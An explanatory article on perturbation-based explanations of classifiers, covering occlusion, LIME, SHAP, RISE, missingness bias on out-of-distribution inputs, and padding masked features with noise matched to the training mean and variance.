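# Padding masked inputs with baseline noise in perturbation-based explanations of classifiers

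## What is a perturbation-based explanation, and why must the gap be filled?

A perturbation-based explanation accounts for one prediction of a machine-learning classifier by hiding parts of the input, running the classifier again and recording how its output changes. Researchers apply the technique to photographs, text, medical records and sensor recordings. Many versions need only the classifier's outputs, so they also work on commercial systems that outsiders can't access except through a web interface.

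Nearly every classifier requires a complete input, so hiding part of it means putting something else in its place, and the replacement can itself change the output. The usual replacements are a constant, such as zero or flat grey, and, for images, a blurred copy of the hidden part. Another option is random noise with the same mean and variance as the training data.

### Classifiers and attributions

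A classifier is a function that takes an input of fixed size and returns one score for each class on a fixed list. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines a network that takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and returns 1,000 probabilities, one for each kind of object in the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. Similarly, a heartbeat classifier takes several seconds of voltages and returns one score for a normal rhythm and one for each kind of abnormal rhythm. Below, x is the input and f(x) is the score for the class of interest.

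A feature is one unit of the input that an investigator can hide, such as a pixel, an image patch, a word or one sensor's value at one time. The investigator chooses the unit, which need not be the one the classifier computes with. For image networks, investigators often hide whole patches because a list of 50,000 pixel scores is hard to read.

Training adjusts the classifier's internal weights until its outputs on labelled examples agree with the labels. It is hard to tell from millions of weights why the classifier made a particular prediction. Attribution addresses this problem, and *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) describes it as finding the parts of an input most responsible for the output. An attribution gives each feature a score for how much it mattered to the prediction. Under the usual sign convention, set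 out in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), a large positive score means that the feature pushed the output up, a large negative score that it pushed the output down, and a score near zero that it made little difference.

### A dog, a ball and a grey square

Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a test photograph of a pomeranian and a ball, and recorded the network's probability of "pomeranian" at each position. For most positions, the network's top answer stayed the same. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability fell sharply, and if the ball was still in view, the top answer became "tennis ball". Plotting the probabilities by the square's position gives a map of which parts of the picture the prediction depended on.

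Such a map can highlight a different part of the image from the one that most strongly activates a layer inside the network. In a photograph of a car, the lettering on the bodywork produced the strongest response in one of the upper layers, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, tested whether explanations of this kind help people catch a bad classifier. They deliberately trained a bad one on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Then they showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, eight of them correct. Ten students trusted the classifier and 12 named snow as a possible cue. After the students saw the same ten pictures with explanations, three trusted it and 25 named snow. The experiment was small and the classifier was rigged, but it exposed a mistake that people can easily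 miss if they only count correct answers.

### The main families of methods

A mask is a list of numbers, one per feature, where 1 keeps the feature and 0 hides it. A soft mask also allows values in between, which partly fade a feature. Most perturbation methods differ in which masks they use and in how they turn the resulting outputs into scores.

**Occlusion**, the grey-square procedure, hides one region at a time and scores it by the drop in output, f(x) minus f(x with that region hidden). *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) points out that this misses interactions between regions. Suppose a face detector returns 0.90 for a complete photograph, 0.85 with either eye hidden and 0.10 with both hidden (invented numbers). Occlusion gives each eye a score of 0.05, although hiding both lowers the output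 by 0.80.

Ribeiro and colleagues used **LIME** (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) on the huskies. LIME cuts an image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and greys out random sets of them. It then fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs, giving more weight to samples close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) still follows the same steps for document images.

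**SHAP**, or SHapley Additive exPlanations, takes its scoring rule from the theory of cooperative games. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, reveal the features one after another, in every possible order, and average the change in output at the moment a given feature appears. If v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are visible, and there are d features, the score of feature i is

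φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. In the face example an eye adds 0.75 when it appears first and 0.05 when it appears second, so each eye scores 0.40 and the two scores add up to the full 0.80. The number of sets doubles with every extra feature, so a practical version, Kernel SHAP, estimates the scores from a sample of masks with a regression much like LIME's.

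**RISE**, or Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), uses no fitted model. It draws many random masks and scores each pixel by the classifier's average output over the masks that keep that pixel visible. It draws each mask on a coarse grid and enlarges it smoothly into a soft mask with no hard edges.

**Learned masks** are found by optimization instead of random sampling. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) starts from a rough mask and improves it by gradient descent, looking for the smallest region whose removal makes the class score collapse. This requires access to the classifier's gradients. The method must balance the size of the region against the fall in the score, and the right balance is not obvious; Fong and colleagues later fixed the area in advance and searched for the best mask of that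 size. For time series, *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues, 2026) reports that masking methods now dominate and that learned masks have done better than adaptations of LIME and SHAP.

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) examined 26 explanation methods, including LIME, and found that three choices define each one: how to remove features, which output to track and how to summarize the results as scores. The choices are independent, so one can, for example, change what LIME puts in the hidden patches and keep its regression.

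### Why a hidden feature still needs a value

We can't compute v(S) directly from the classifier f, because f is a function of all d features and has no output for an input with some of them absent. An image network multiplies every pixel value by weights and adds up the products, so it needs a number at every position. Removing a pixel would shift the pixels after it onto the wrong weights. Lundberg and Lee, and Covert and colleagues, both start from the fact that most models can't take inputs with missing features.

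The gap does not always have to be filled. Deleting a word from a text often leaves a valid input. When a program reaches a question about a hidden feature in a decision tree, it can follow both branches and average the results, weighting each branch by the share of training examples that went that way. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) describes this as one variant of SHAP. With very few features, a researcher could train a separate classifier for every subset, but 20 features would already require more than a million classifiers. A researcher could also train one classifier on inputs with gaps from the start. None of these options is available for an ordinary image or time-series network that somebody else has already trained.

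A classifier treats zero as a real value, not as a missing one. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a medical classifier that uses blood sugar as a feature and has learned that low blood sugar is dangerous. Replacing a hidden reading with 0 therefore describes a patient close to death, rather than a patient with no reading.

So the gap needs a fill, meaning whatever values go where features were hidden. The baseline is the reference value or distribution that supplies the fill. For a mask m and a fill b, the classifier receives

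x̃ᵢ = mᵢ xᵢ + (1 − mᵢ) bᵢ

at each feature i. With mᵢ = 1 the original value survives, with mᵢ = 0 the fill replaces it, and with mᵢ = 0.3 the result is 30 per cent original and 70 per cent fill. Padding, here, means filling hidden positions in this way, and x̃ is the padded input. (The word has another common use in machine learning, for lengthening short sequences to a standard size, which has nothing to do with this one.)

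The usual fills are these:

| Fill | What stands in a hidden position | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The number 0 | RISE |
| Mean or other constant | An average value, or a default such as grey | LIME on images |
| Blur | A smeared version of the surrounding pixels | Learned masks of Fong and Vedaldi |
| Noise | A random draw | Also tried by Fong and Vedaldi |
| Values from other examples | Readings from a background dataset, with the outputs averaged | Kernel SHAP |
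| Neighbouring moments | Values of the same feature at nearby times | Dynamask, for time series |
| Generated content | Material synthesised by a second model | LIME-G, a variant of LIME |

Some rows overlap. Zeiler and Fergus subtract the average training image from every input before the first layer, so a zero after the subtraction is the average colour. There are also several kinds of noise. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a 2014 version of occlusion that uses a patch of random pixel values instead of the grey square, and Fong and Vedaldi drew Gaussian noise independently for each pixel. Matched noise is drawn separately for each feature from a Gaussian with that feature's mean and variance in the training data.

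Dynamask, the method introduced in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (2021), fills a hidden time step using the steps just before or after it. A conditional fill goes further by being consistent with the features left visible. Because the fill can be chosen independently of the rest of the method, *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) creates LIME-G by replacing LIME's grey patches with content synthesised from the rest of the picture and leaving everything else unchanged.

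### Sufficiency, necessity, deletion and insertion

Features can matter to a prediction in two ways. They are sufficient if keeping only them preserves the prediction, and necessary if hiding them changes it. In the face example, the detector still returns 0.85 with just one eye, so either eye is sufficient and neither is necessary. Fong and Vedaldi search for both kinds of features. Their "deletion game" looks for the smallest region that destroys the class score when hidden, and their "preservation game" looks for the smallest region that can sustain the score. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) argues that either kind of explanation is often incomplete without the other, and finds that many common methods do not reliably identify sufficient or necessary features.

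The standard tests of an attribution, which Petsiuk and colleagues named deletion and insertion, use the same two ideas. In deletion, the tester hides features in order of importance, from the highest score down, and plots the classifier's output against the fraction hidden. If the attribution is good, the output drops early, so a small area under the curve is better. In insertion, the tester starts from an input made entirely of fill and reveals features in the same order, so a large area is better. Neither test depends on whether the explanation looks right to a person, who might reject an accurate explanation that highlights the road when the classifier relies on the road to recognise a car. Frehr and colleagues still use both tests, hiding or revealing from 1 to 99 per cent of the features.

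The deletion and insertion tests also need a fill, and researchers choose different ones. Petsiuk and colleagues set deleted pixels to a constant but begin insertion from a heavily blurred image, because sharp edges on a plain background can give the classifier false evidence. *TimeREISE* (2022), a study of time series, begins insertion from a sample of mean values. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion because deletion starts at the real image and stays near it for a while, whereas insertion starts at a black image far from any real input. The choice of fill can therefore affect both the scores in an explanation and the results of testing them.

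### Inputs unlike the training data

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike the data the classifier was trained on, so that training never shaped the output there. The classifier still returns a score, often a confident one. Fong and Vedaldi describe a related set of troublesome images that a network has a negligible probability of meeting in normal operation. A photograph with half its patches painted grey is plausibly such an input, as is a heartbeat recording that drops to exactly zero for two seconds and then resumes.

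A change in output therefore has two possible sources. When the grey square covers the pomeranian's face, the network loses the information in the face, whose effect the investigator wants to measure, but the square also adds something new to the image. The drop in the "pomeranian" score alone does not show how much is due to the missing face and how much to the square. Missingness bias is a systematic shift in a classifier's predictions caused by the act of hiding features rather than by the loss of their information.

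## Why does a classifier misread inputs with features removed?

Each training example adjusts a classifier's weights so that its output is closer to the right answer for that input and for similar inputs, which go through nearly the same arithmetic. On an input unlike any training example, such as a half-black photograph, the output is a by-product of what the classifier learned from other pictures. Statisticians call this extrapolation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, uses the term for what models do when an evaluator zeroes features, blurs them or replaces them with values from other examples.

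### Predictions where there were no data

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give an example with two features, x₁ and x₂. Each lies between 0 and 1 and they are strongly correlated, so the data form a band along the diagonal of a square. The target is x₁ plus a little noise, and x₂ has no influence on it. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 200 points. Inside the band, the forest's predictions depended almost entirely on x₁, but in the two empty corners of the square they also depended on x₂. A tree has no data to split on in an empty corner, so its prediction there is an average from one end of the band or the other, and which end varies from tree to tree.

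A standard way to measure the importance of x₂ is to replace its value in each example with the value from another example chosen at random. This scatters the points over the whole square, including many into the empty corners, where the forest's predictions change with x₂, so a feature with no influence looks important. In a larger simulation with ten features, forests and small neural networks both ranked two correlated features above three others that had the same weight in the true formula. Linear regression ranked them correctly because the true formula was linear, so a straight line that fits inside the band also fits outside it.

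Every replacement value in these simulations was ordinary by itself, but the combinations were new. Hooker and Mentch point out that if the same test were applied to pregnancy status in a model that also uses gender, it would query the model about pregnant men as often as pregnant women. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) give the further examples of retired children and people who left school before they were born, and they count SHAP among the methods that make such queries.

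There is some evidence that the outputs of large neural networks tend to drift towards a constant as inputs move further from the training data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern in tests on eight image and text datasets. The constant was usually close to the best prediction possible without using the input, which for a classifier is the class frequencies in the training data. Each layer multiplies its input by weights and then adds fixed numbers, and the paper's explanation is that the weights respond mostly to the few directions in which training examples varied. A strange input lies largely outside those directions, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the fixed numbers dominate the output.

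Kang and colleagues found exceptions to this drift, including inputs that an attacker has designed to fool the network. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, cite a classifier of handwritten digits that was 91 per cent confident about an image of pure Gaussian noise. So we can't count on a network either to become less confident or to stay confident when half its input is missing. Both behaviours are a problem for an explanation. If the output drifts to a constant, for example, the score of a confident prediction will fall once enough of the picture is hidden, whatever the mask covers.

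### Lost information or a strange input

Suppose v\*(S) is the score the classifier would have returned if it had properly learned to answer from the visible features S alone. The drop that an investigator observes is then a sum of two parts:

f(x) − f(x̃) = [f(x) − v\*(S)] + [v\*(S) − f(x̃)]

The bracket containing f(x) is the effect of losing information, and the bracket containing f(x̃) is the effect of the strange input. In an invented example, the score falls from 0.95 to 0.40. If v\*(S) is 0.80, lost information accounts for 0.15 of the drop and the strange input for 0.40. If v\*(S) is 0.45, they account for 0.50 and 0.05. The investigator sees a drop of 0.55 in both cases and can't find v\*(S) by running the same classifier again.

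Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much the strangeness of altered inputs could reduce a classifier's accuracy. They used ResNet-50, a standard image network, which classified 76.68 per cent of clean ImageNet test pictures correctly. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in every picture with a constant, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. They then trained new networks of the same design from scratch on pictures altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information needed to name the object was therefore still in the remaining pixels, but the original network did not use it. The comparison cannot show exactly how much of the original network's drop came from strangeness and how much from lost information, because the new networks may have learned cues that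 the original never used.

Hooker and colleagues also ran a test on artificial data, where they knew that only four of the 16 features carried any information about the label. They removed features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. The original linear model's accuracy still fell quickly, while models that they retrained after each removal lost no accuracy until the 12 were gone. I think the strangeness of the altered inputs explains only part of the original model's drop, although it seems to explain all of it.

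The 12 features shared a source of random noise with the other four, so a linear model could use them to subtract that noise. The original model probably relied on them, even though they held no information about the label.

### Mazes and crossword puzzles

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman et al., 2022), the fullest study of the problem in images, compares ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture and needs a complete grid of pixels. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers representing the patch and its position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so an investigator can drop the tokens of hidden patches without replacing them.

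Jain and colleagues removed 16-by-16-pixel patches, a few at a time, from 10,000 ImageNet validation images. They blacked out the patches for ResNet-50 and dropped the corresponding tokens for ViT-S. They tested three removal orders: random, most salient first and least salient first.

Blacking out patches in a picture of a flatworm changed ResNet-50's prediction to "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on the patches. ViT-S still predicted "flatworm" or switched to "sea slug". Across the whole set, both networks' predictions were spread about evenly over the classes when the pictures were clean. With half of each picture black, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while those of ViT-S stayed roughly evenly spread.

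ResNet-50's predictions also changed quickly when the least salient patches were removed first. This alone proves little, because the saliency ranking was only a rough guide to what the network used. The kind of mistake is better evidence. Jain and colleagues measured how close each new prediction was in meaning to the original, using WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. With a quarter of the picture hidden, ResNet-50's new predictions were already largely unrelated to the original ones, while ViT-S's were still related. A person who sees only part of a picture of a flatworm might guess a sea slug, but is unlikely to guess a crossword puzzle. The drift that Kang and colleagues describe could also concentrate the predictions on a few classes, but it would not explain why two of the most common ones look like grids of dark squares.

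*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian, 2023) gives a further reason to doubt that lost information is the main cause. With a technique that masks and pads the input of every layer, a ResNet-50 kept its ImageNet accuracy above 70 per cent with up to half of the image removed in patches of the same size.

The main comparison by Jain and colleagues changes both the network and the method of removing patches. To separate the two effects, they also tested ViT-S with patches painted black. It showed less bias than ResNet-50 but more than it did with dropped tokens, so the network's design and the removal method both matter.

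Changing the fill colour did not help ResNet-50, which gave much the same results with the dataset's average colour, one random colour per picture, and a random colour for every pixel, a simple form of noise fill. Blur reduced the bias without removing it, but it also hides less, since Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise the objects in fully blurred pictures. Very large patches also reduced the bias. Three other convolutional designs and a version of ResNet-50 hardened against attacks gave similar results to the main ones.

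These errors carry over into explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight fill colours and compared the patches it ranked highest. On average, the top patches for two colours agreed barely more than random choices would. If black or red patches lowered every score by the same amount, the ranking would not change, so the damage must vary between patches or between combinations of patches. The explanations of ViT-S agreed perfectly, but only because masked patches were removed by dropping their tokens, which involves no fill colour.

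They then ran a deletion test on each network, counting how often the answer changed, with four rankings:

- LIME's ranking for that network
- LIME's ranking for a twin trained from a different random seed
- LIME's ranking for the other architecture
- a random ranking

For ResNet-50, all four rankings changed the answer at about the same rate, and the learned masks of Fong and Vedaldi also did no better than random. A deletion test with black patches therefore could not distinguish a real explanation from a random one on this network. For ViT-S, the network's own ranking changed the answer most often, followed by its twin's, and the other two had little effect.

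### A tumour that turns healthy

A skew towards "maze" is easier to notice than a skew in a medical classifier with two classes, where either answer is plausible. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give the example of a vision transformer they had adapted to brain scans. It classified a complete scan as "tumor", and did the same when only part of the relevant region was visible. When they masked irrelevant regions and left the tumour in view, the prediction changed to "healthy". Across many scans, masking pushed predictions towards "healthy" even when they left the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be, unmasked. An occlusion map of such a classifier would give the irrelevant regions high scores as evidence for a tumour, because hiding them lowers the tumour score.

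This network was also a transformer, but Sridhar and colleagues set the hidden patches to zero instead of dropping their tokens. The architecture alone evidently does not prevent the problem. Built-in handling of missing values does not prevent it either. XGBoost, a widely used program for building decision trees, accepts missing values directly, but this feature made the bias worse on two medical datasets.

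To measure the bias, Sridhar and colleagues compare how often the classifier gives each answer on masked and on clean inputs. Let p_c be the share of clean inputs that it assigns to class c, and q_c the share of masked inputs. Missingness bias is then the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

D_KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_c q_c ln(q_c / p_c)

It is zero when the two sets of frequencies match and grows as they separate. Suppose the classifier calls half of the clean scans "tumor" and half "healthy", but only 10 per cent of the masked scans "tumor" and 90 per cent "healthy" (invented frequencies). Then

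D_KL = 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) ≈ −0.161 + 0.529 = 0.368.

With a milder shift, to 40 and 60 per cent, the divergence is 0.020. Jain and colleagues instead reported entropy, which measures how evenly the answers spread over the classes. When the clean answers spread evenly over K classes, the divergence equals ln K minus the entropy of the masked answers, so the two measures carry the same information.

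The formula can miss a bias because it compares only the total number of predictions for each class. If masking turned every "tumor" into "healthy" and every "healthy" into "tumor", the frequencies in the example would stay at half and half and the measure would be zero. The measure can also be positive when there is no bias. If a classifier calls 60 per cent of clean scans "tumor", matching the true rate, and the scans are then hidden completely, its best guess is "tumor" every time because that class is more likely. The divergence is ln(1 / 0.6), or about 0.51, and all of it comes from lost information. The measure is most convincing as evidence of bias when the hidden regions are irrelevant, as in the brain scan, or when the classes that masking favours would be unreasonable guesses.

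Altering features can also affect classes unevenly in data other than images. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) tested five attribution methods on four time-series datasets and found that the same way of altering features could work far better for some classes than for others. The strategies that did best on average often had the most uneven effects, so an average over classes can hide these differences.

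### Is it still the model's true behaviour?

A simple objection is that the investigator asked about this classifier, and this classifier returns "healthy" for the masked scan. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, take this objection seriously enough to give up the two-causes argument. They write that for a single trained model there is "no ambiguity" about what caused a drop: replacing the features changed the prediction. The quantity v\*(S) above describes a model trained on different data, not the one the investigator asked about.

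Hase and colleagues instead base their argument on what readers expect. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, had argued that an explanation can be accurate about causes inside a model and still mislead people who take it to be about something else. Hase and colleagues call such an explanation socially misaligned. They argue that people who read an attribution expect to learn how the model came to treat features as evidence, which should depend on the training data and the learning procedure. On inputs unlike the training data, the output also depends heavily on the model's prior (whatever its design and settings favoured before it saw the data) and on the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples.

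They illustrate this with a language model trained to judge the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain a prediction, an investigator replaces the word with a special placeholder token and takes the difference in score. Every explanation therefore subtracts the model's score for the placeholder, a token that never occurs in the dictionary. Suppose the model gives "superb" a positive score of 0.95 and the placeholder 0.50 (again with invented numbers). The word then gets an attribution of 0.45. A copy trained with another seed might give every dictionary word the same score but the placeholder 0.90, which would shrink the attribution to 0.05 even though both copies learned the same thing about "superb".

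*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found, in vision, medical imaging, language and health records, that models with equal accuracy on ordinary test data performed differently on stress tests when only an arbitrary choice such as the seed had changed. This is consistent with the argument, although stress tests are not the same as masked inputs. Hase and colleagues also found that explanation scores often changed considerably in models trained on masked inputs. But they concede that seeds affect ordinary predictions too, so the difference is one of degree. Their illustration also does not show how much of a typical attribution comes from the seed. A direct test would compare many copies of a model that differ only in the seed. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) does this with 200 copies of a text classifier,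 but for an explanation method that hides no features.

For some purposes, the classifier's output on the masked input, f(x̃), is the right thing to measure, even when it is strange. An engineer may want to know what a car's classifier does when mud covers part of the lens, or what a heartbeat monitor does when its sensor drops to zero. The classifier will receive such inputs in use, so there is no need to imagine a different model.

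"Covering the dog's face with a grey square lowered the score" is a fact about the model. An attribution usually goes further and infers that the face mattered to the prediction. That inference is valid only if the square is a neutral stand-in for an absent face. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) makes a similar point about SHAP, arguing that evaluating a model where it is untrained is not a controlled study of what the model depends on. Reporting only the change in score and the fill used would largely answer the complaint about readers' expectations, but it would leave little of the explanation. In the LIME experiment, eight fill colours gave eight accurate accounts of how ResNet-50 behaves, but these accounts barely agreed on which patches were important.

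Because the explanation depends on strange inputs, someone can also deceive its readers by building a classifier that uses race or gender on real inputs but not on the ones the explanation method queries.

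## How does padding with matched noise work?

Matched noise has the same mean and variance as each feature in the training data. It is meant to make padded inputs less strange without changing the classifier. For example, hiding part of a heartbeat recording no longer makes the signal drop to exactly zero. The method requires only a sample of the training data and the ability to run the classifier.

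### The recipe

For an input x and a mask m, the investigator does the following:

1. For every feature i, compute the mean μᵢ and the variance σᵢ² of its values over the training set.
2. For every feature, draw a random value bᵢ from the Gaussian N(μᵢ, σᵢ²), independently of all the other features.
3. Form the padded input x̃ᵢ = mᵢ xᵢ + (1 − mᵢ) bᵢ.
4. Run the classifier on x̃ and record the score f(x̃).
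5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh draws and average the scores.

The first step is needed only once per dataset. A time-series dataset with 17 sensors and 600 time steps has 10,200 means and 10,200 variances.

In an invented example, a sensor records five readings, and a classifier returns 1 if any reading is above 9 and 0 otherwise. A real classifier would respond more gradually, but this one makes the arithmetic easy to check. The investigator hides the third and fourth readings.

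| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original x | 2 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Training mean μ | 2 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Training standard deviation σ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Mask m | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First noise draw b | 1.7 | 6.1 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Padded input x̃ | 2 | 6 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 1 |

The original series scores 1 because its reading of 10 is above 9. The first padded series has no reading above 9, so it scores 0. Suppose a second draw fills the gap with 9.8 and 4.6, so that the series scores 1. Two more draws fill it with 5.4 and 5.8, then 7.2 and 3.2, and both series score 0. The average score over the four draws is 0.25.

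With unlimited draws, the average would converge to 0.164. The third reading has a 0.159 probability of exceeding 9, which happens when its noise is more than one standard deviation above the mean, and the fourth reading adds about 0.005. Hiding the two readings therefore lowers the score by 0.836.

The formula in step 3 also works with soft masks, but then the match is no longer exact. With mᵢ = 0.5, a feature becomes the average of its original value and the noise. Its mean over the whole dataset is still right, but its variance is (0.5² + 0.5²)σᵢ², half the original variance, because the deviations of two independent values partly cancel when averaged.

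*Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency* (Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2023) gives another reason to avoid soft masks in time series. Suppose a prediction depends on the third reading being the largest, and a mask keeps 60 per cent of the third reading and 90 per cent of the fourth. Multiplying the readings above by this mask gives 6.0 and 4.5. The third is still larger, so the prediction doesn't change, but the mask marks the fourth as more important. The paper's method, TimeX, therefore uses masks containing only zeros and ones.

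### From arbitrary noise to matched noise

Fong and Vedaldi gave the padding formula for images in 2017, with b as either a constant, the average colour, or Gaussian noise drawn independently for each pixel. Their third fill, blur, does not fit the formula because it replaces each pixel with a Gaussian-weighted average of its neighbours, with a standard deviation of up to 10 pixels.

They did not tie the noise to the statistics of the training data, and they used blur for most of their results. Noise and constant fills can create sharp colour contrasts, which a learned mask tends to exploit. In one photograph, a mask trained with a constant fill lowered the scores by adding sharp, unnatural shapes to the sky instead of covering the pole the network had recognised. They reduced this problem by making masks smooth and shifting them slightly at random during the search.

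Blur hides less of the input, as the tests by Jain and colleagues show. Covert and colleagues note that large, smooth objects such as mountains remain visible after blurring. Matched noise avoids this problem because it depends only on the training set, not on the hidden values.

The same kind of noise has long been used for tabular data. According to DIANNA's *Source code for lime_tabular*, the documentation of a software wrapper around LIME, the program draws each numerical feature from a standard Gaussian and rescales it to the training mean and standard deviation. By default, according to Covert and colleagues, LIME instead divides each feature's range into bins, picks a bin other than the one containing the original value, and draws from a truncated Gaussian inside it. The fill therefore depends on the value being hidden.

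In image explanation, Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, estimated the mean and variance of their noise from the training set. Queen and colleagues later wrote the baseline for time series as a product of separate Gaussians,

B = ∏ N(μₜₖ, σₜₖ²),

with one factor for each time t and sensor k. Statisticians call such a distribution factorised, and it means that no draw affects any other. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TIMEX++*, use the same baseline and call padding with Gaussian noise routine.

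Liu and colleagues reason that a series with gaps is out-of-distribution, but that a series padded using suitable means and variances might not be. They offer no proof, and they concede that padding only partly solves the problem in practice. In their own measurements, it brought series closer to the training data on one measure but not on others. Their method therefore treats the padded series as a rough draft. A second network produces a new series, and is trained to keep it close to the draft while pulling it towards the distribution of real data. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) still build the draft the same way in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*.

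*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) lists Gaussian noise as an out-of-distribution fill, along with constants and blur.

### Why match both the mean and the variance?

A unit in the first layer of a typical network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, y = Σ wᵢxᵢ. If the inputs are independent, its output has

mean Σ wᵢμᵢ and variance Σ wᵢ²σᵢ².

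The inputs affect these formulas only through their means and variances. Replacing some inputs with independent noise that has the same means and variances therefore preserves the output's mean and variance over the dataset, regardless of the weights or which inputs are hidden.

Take a unit with 100 independent inputs, each with weight 0.1, mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2. On real data, its output has mean 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5. Its variance is 100 × 0.1² × 0.2² = 0.04, so its standard deviation is 0.2. The table shows what happens over many examples when half of the features are hidden.

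| Fill | Mean output | Standard deviation of output |
|---|---|---|
| None (real data) | 5.0 | 0.20 |
| Zero | 2.5 | 0.14 |
| Unmatched noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 2.5 | 0.72 |
| Mean | 5.0 | 0.14 |
| Matched noise | 5.0 | 0.20 |

Filling masked inputs with zeros halves the mean output. This moves it down by 12.5 of the original standard deviations, far outside the range the next layer received in training. Noise with the wrong mean is no better in this respect, and it also makes the output vary more than three times as widely as it should.

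Mean fill keeps all the outputs well inside the usual range, but the loss of spread affects later layers. Suppose a unit in the next layer responds only when this output is above 5.3. If the outputs are roughly Gaussian, that happens for about 6.7 per cent of real inputs but only 1.7 per cent of mean-filled ones. If the investigator hides all 100 features, the output is exactly 5 every time and the second unit never responds.

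Networks can also detect the missing variation directly. One measure of a signal's roughness is the average squared distance of the 100 inputs from 0.5. It is about 0.04 on real data, but mean fill lowers it to about 0.02 because the filled half contributes nothing. If the inputs are Gaussian, 0.02 is about 3.5 standard deviations below the normal value. Any part of the network that responds to roughness would treat the mean-filled input as unusually flat. Matched noise keeps the value at about 0.04.

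Matching only the mean and variance might be enough, because a sum of many small independent contributions is close to Gaussian even when the individual contributions are not, and a Gaussian is fully described by its mean and variance. A unit with 100 similar weights would therefore behave almost the same with matched noise as with real values. The argument is weaker for a unit that relies on two or three inputs, because each input's distribution matters more.

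If the features are independent and Gaussian, and the investigator chooses the mask without looking at the input, the padded input has exactly the same distribution as the training data. This is the precise version of what Liu and colleagues hope for. But real pixels and sensor readings are correlated, which adds terms to the variance formula that independent noise does not reproduce. The same calculation applies to the inputs of any later layer, so the investigator can also add the noise inside the network.

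### Averaging over the noise

The score from a single noisy fill depends on chance, as the four draws in the example show. The average fill, which puts μᵢ in every hidden position, requires only one run of the classifier, but its score can differ from the average score over the noise. In the example, the average fill produces the series 2, 6, 7, 4, 1, which scores 0, while the average score over the noise is 0.164.

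The two answers agree if the classifier is linear, because the average of the outputs then equals the output on the average input. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) relies on this property to simplify SHAP for linear models. Lundberg and Lee also substitute the mean input, in two explicit steps. They first assume that the features are independent, so they can draw the hidden values without regard to the visible ones. Then they assume that the model is linear, so they can replace all the draws with their mean.

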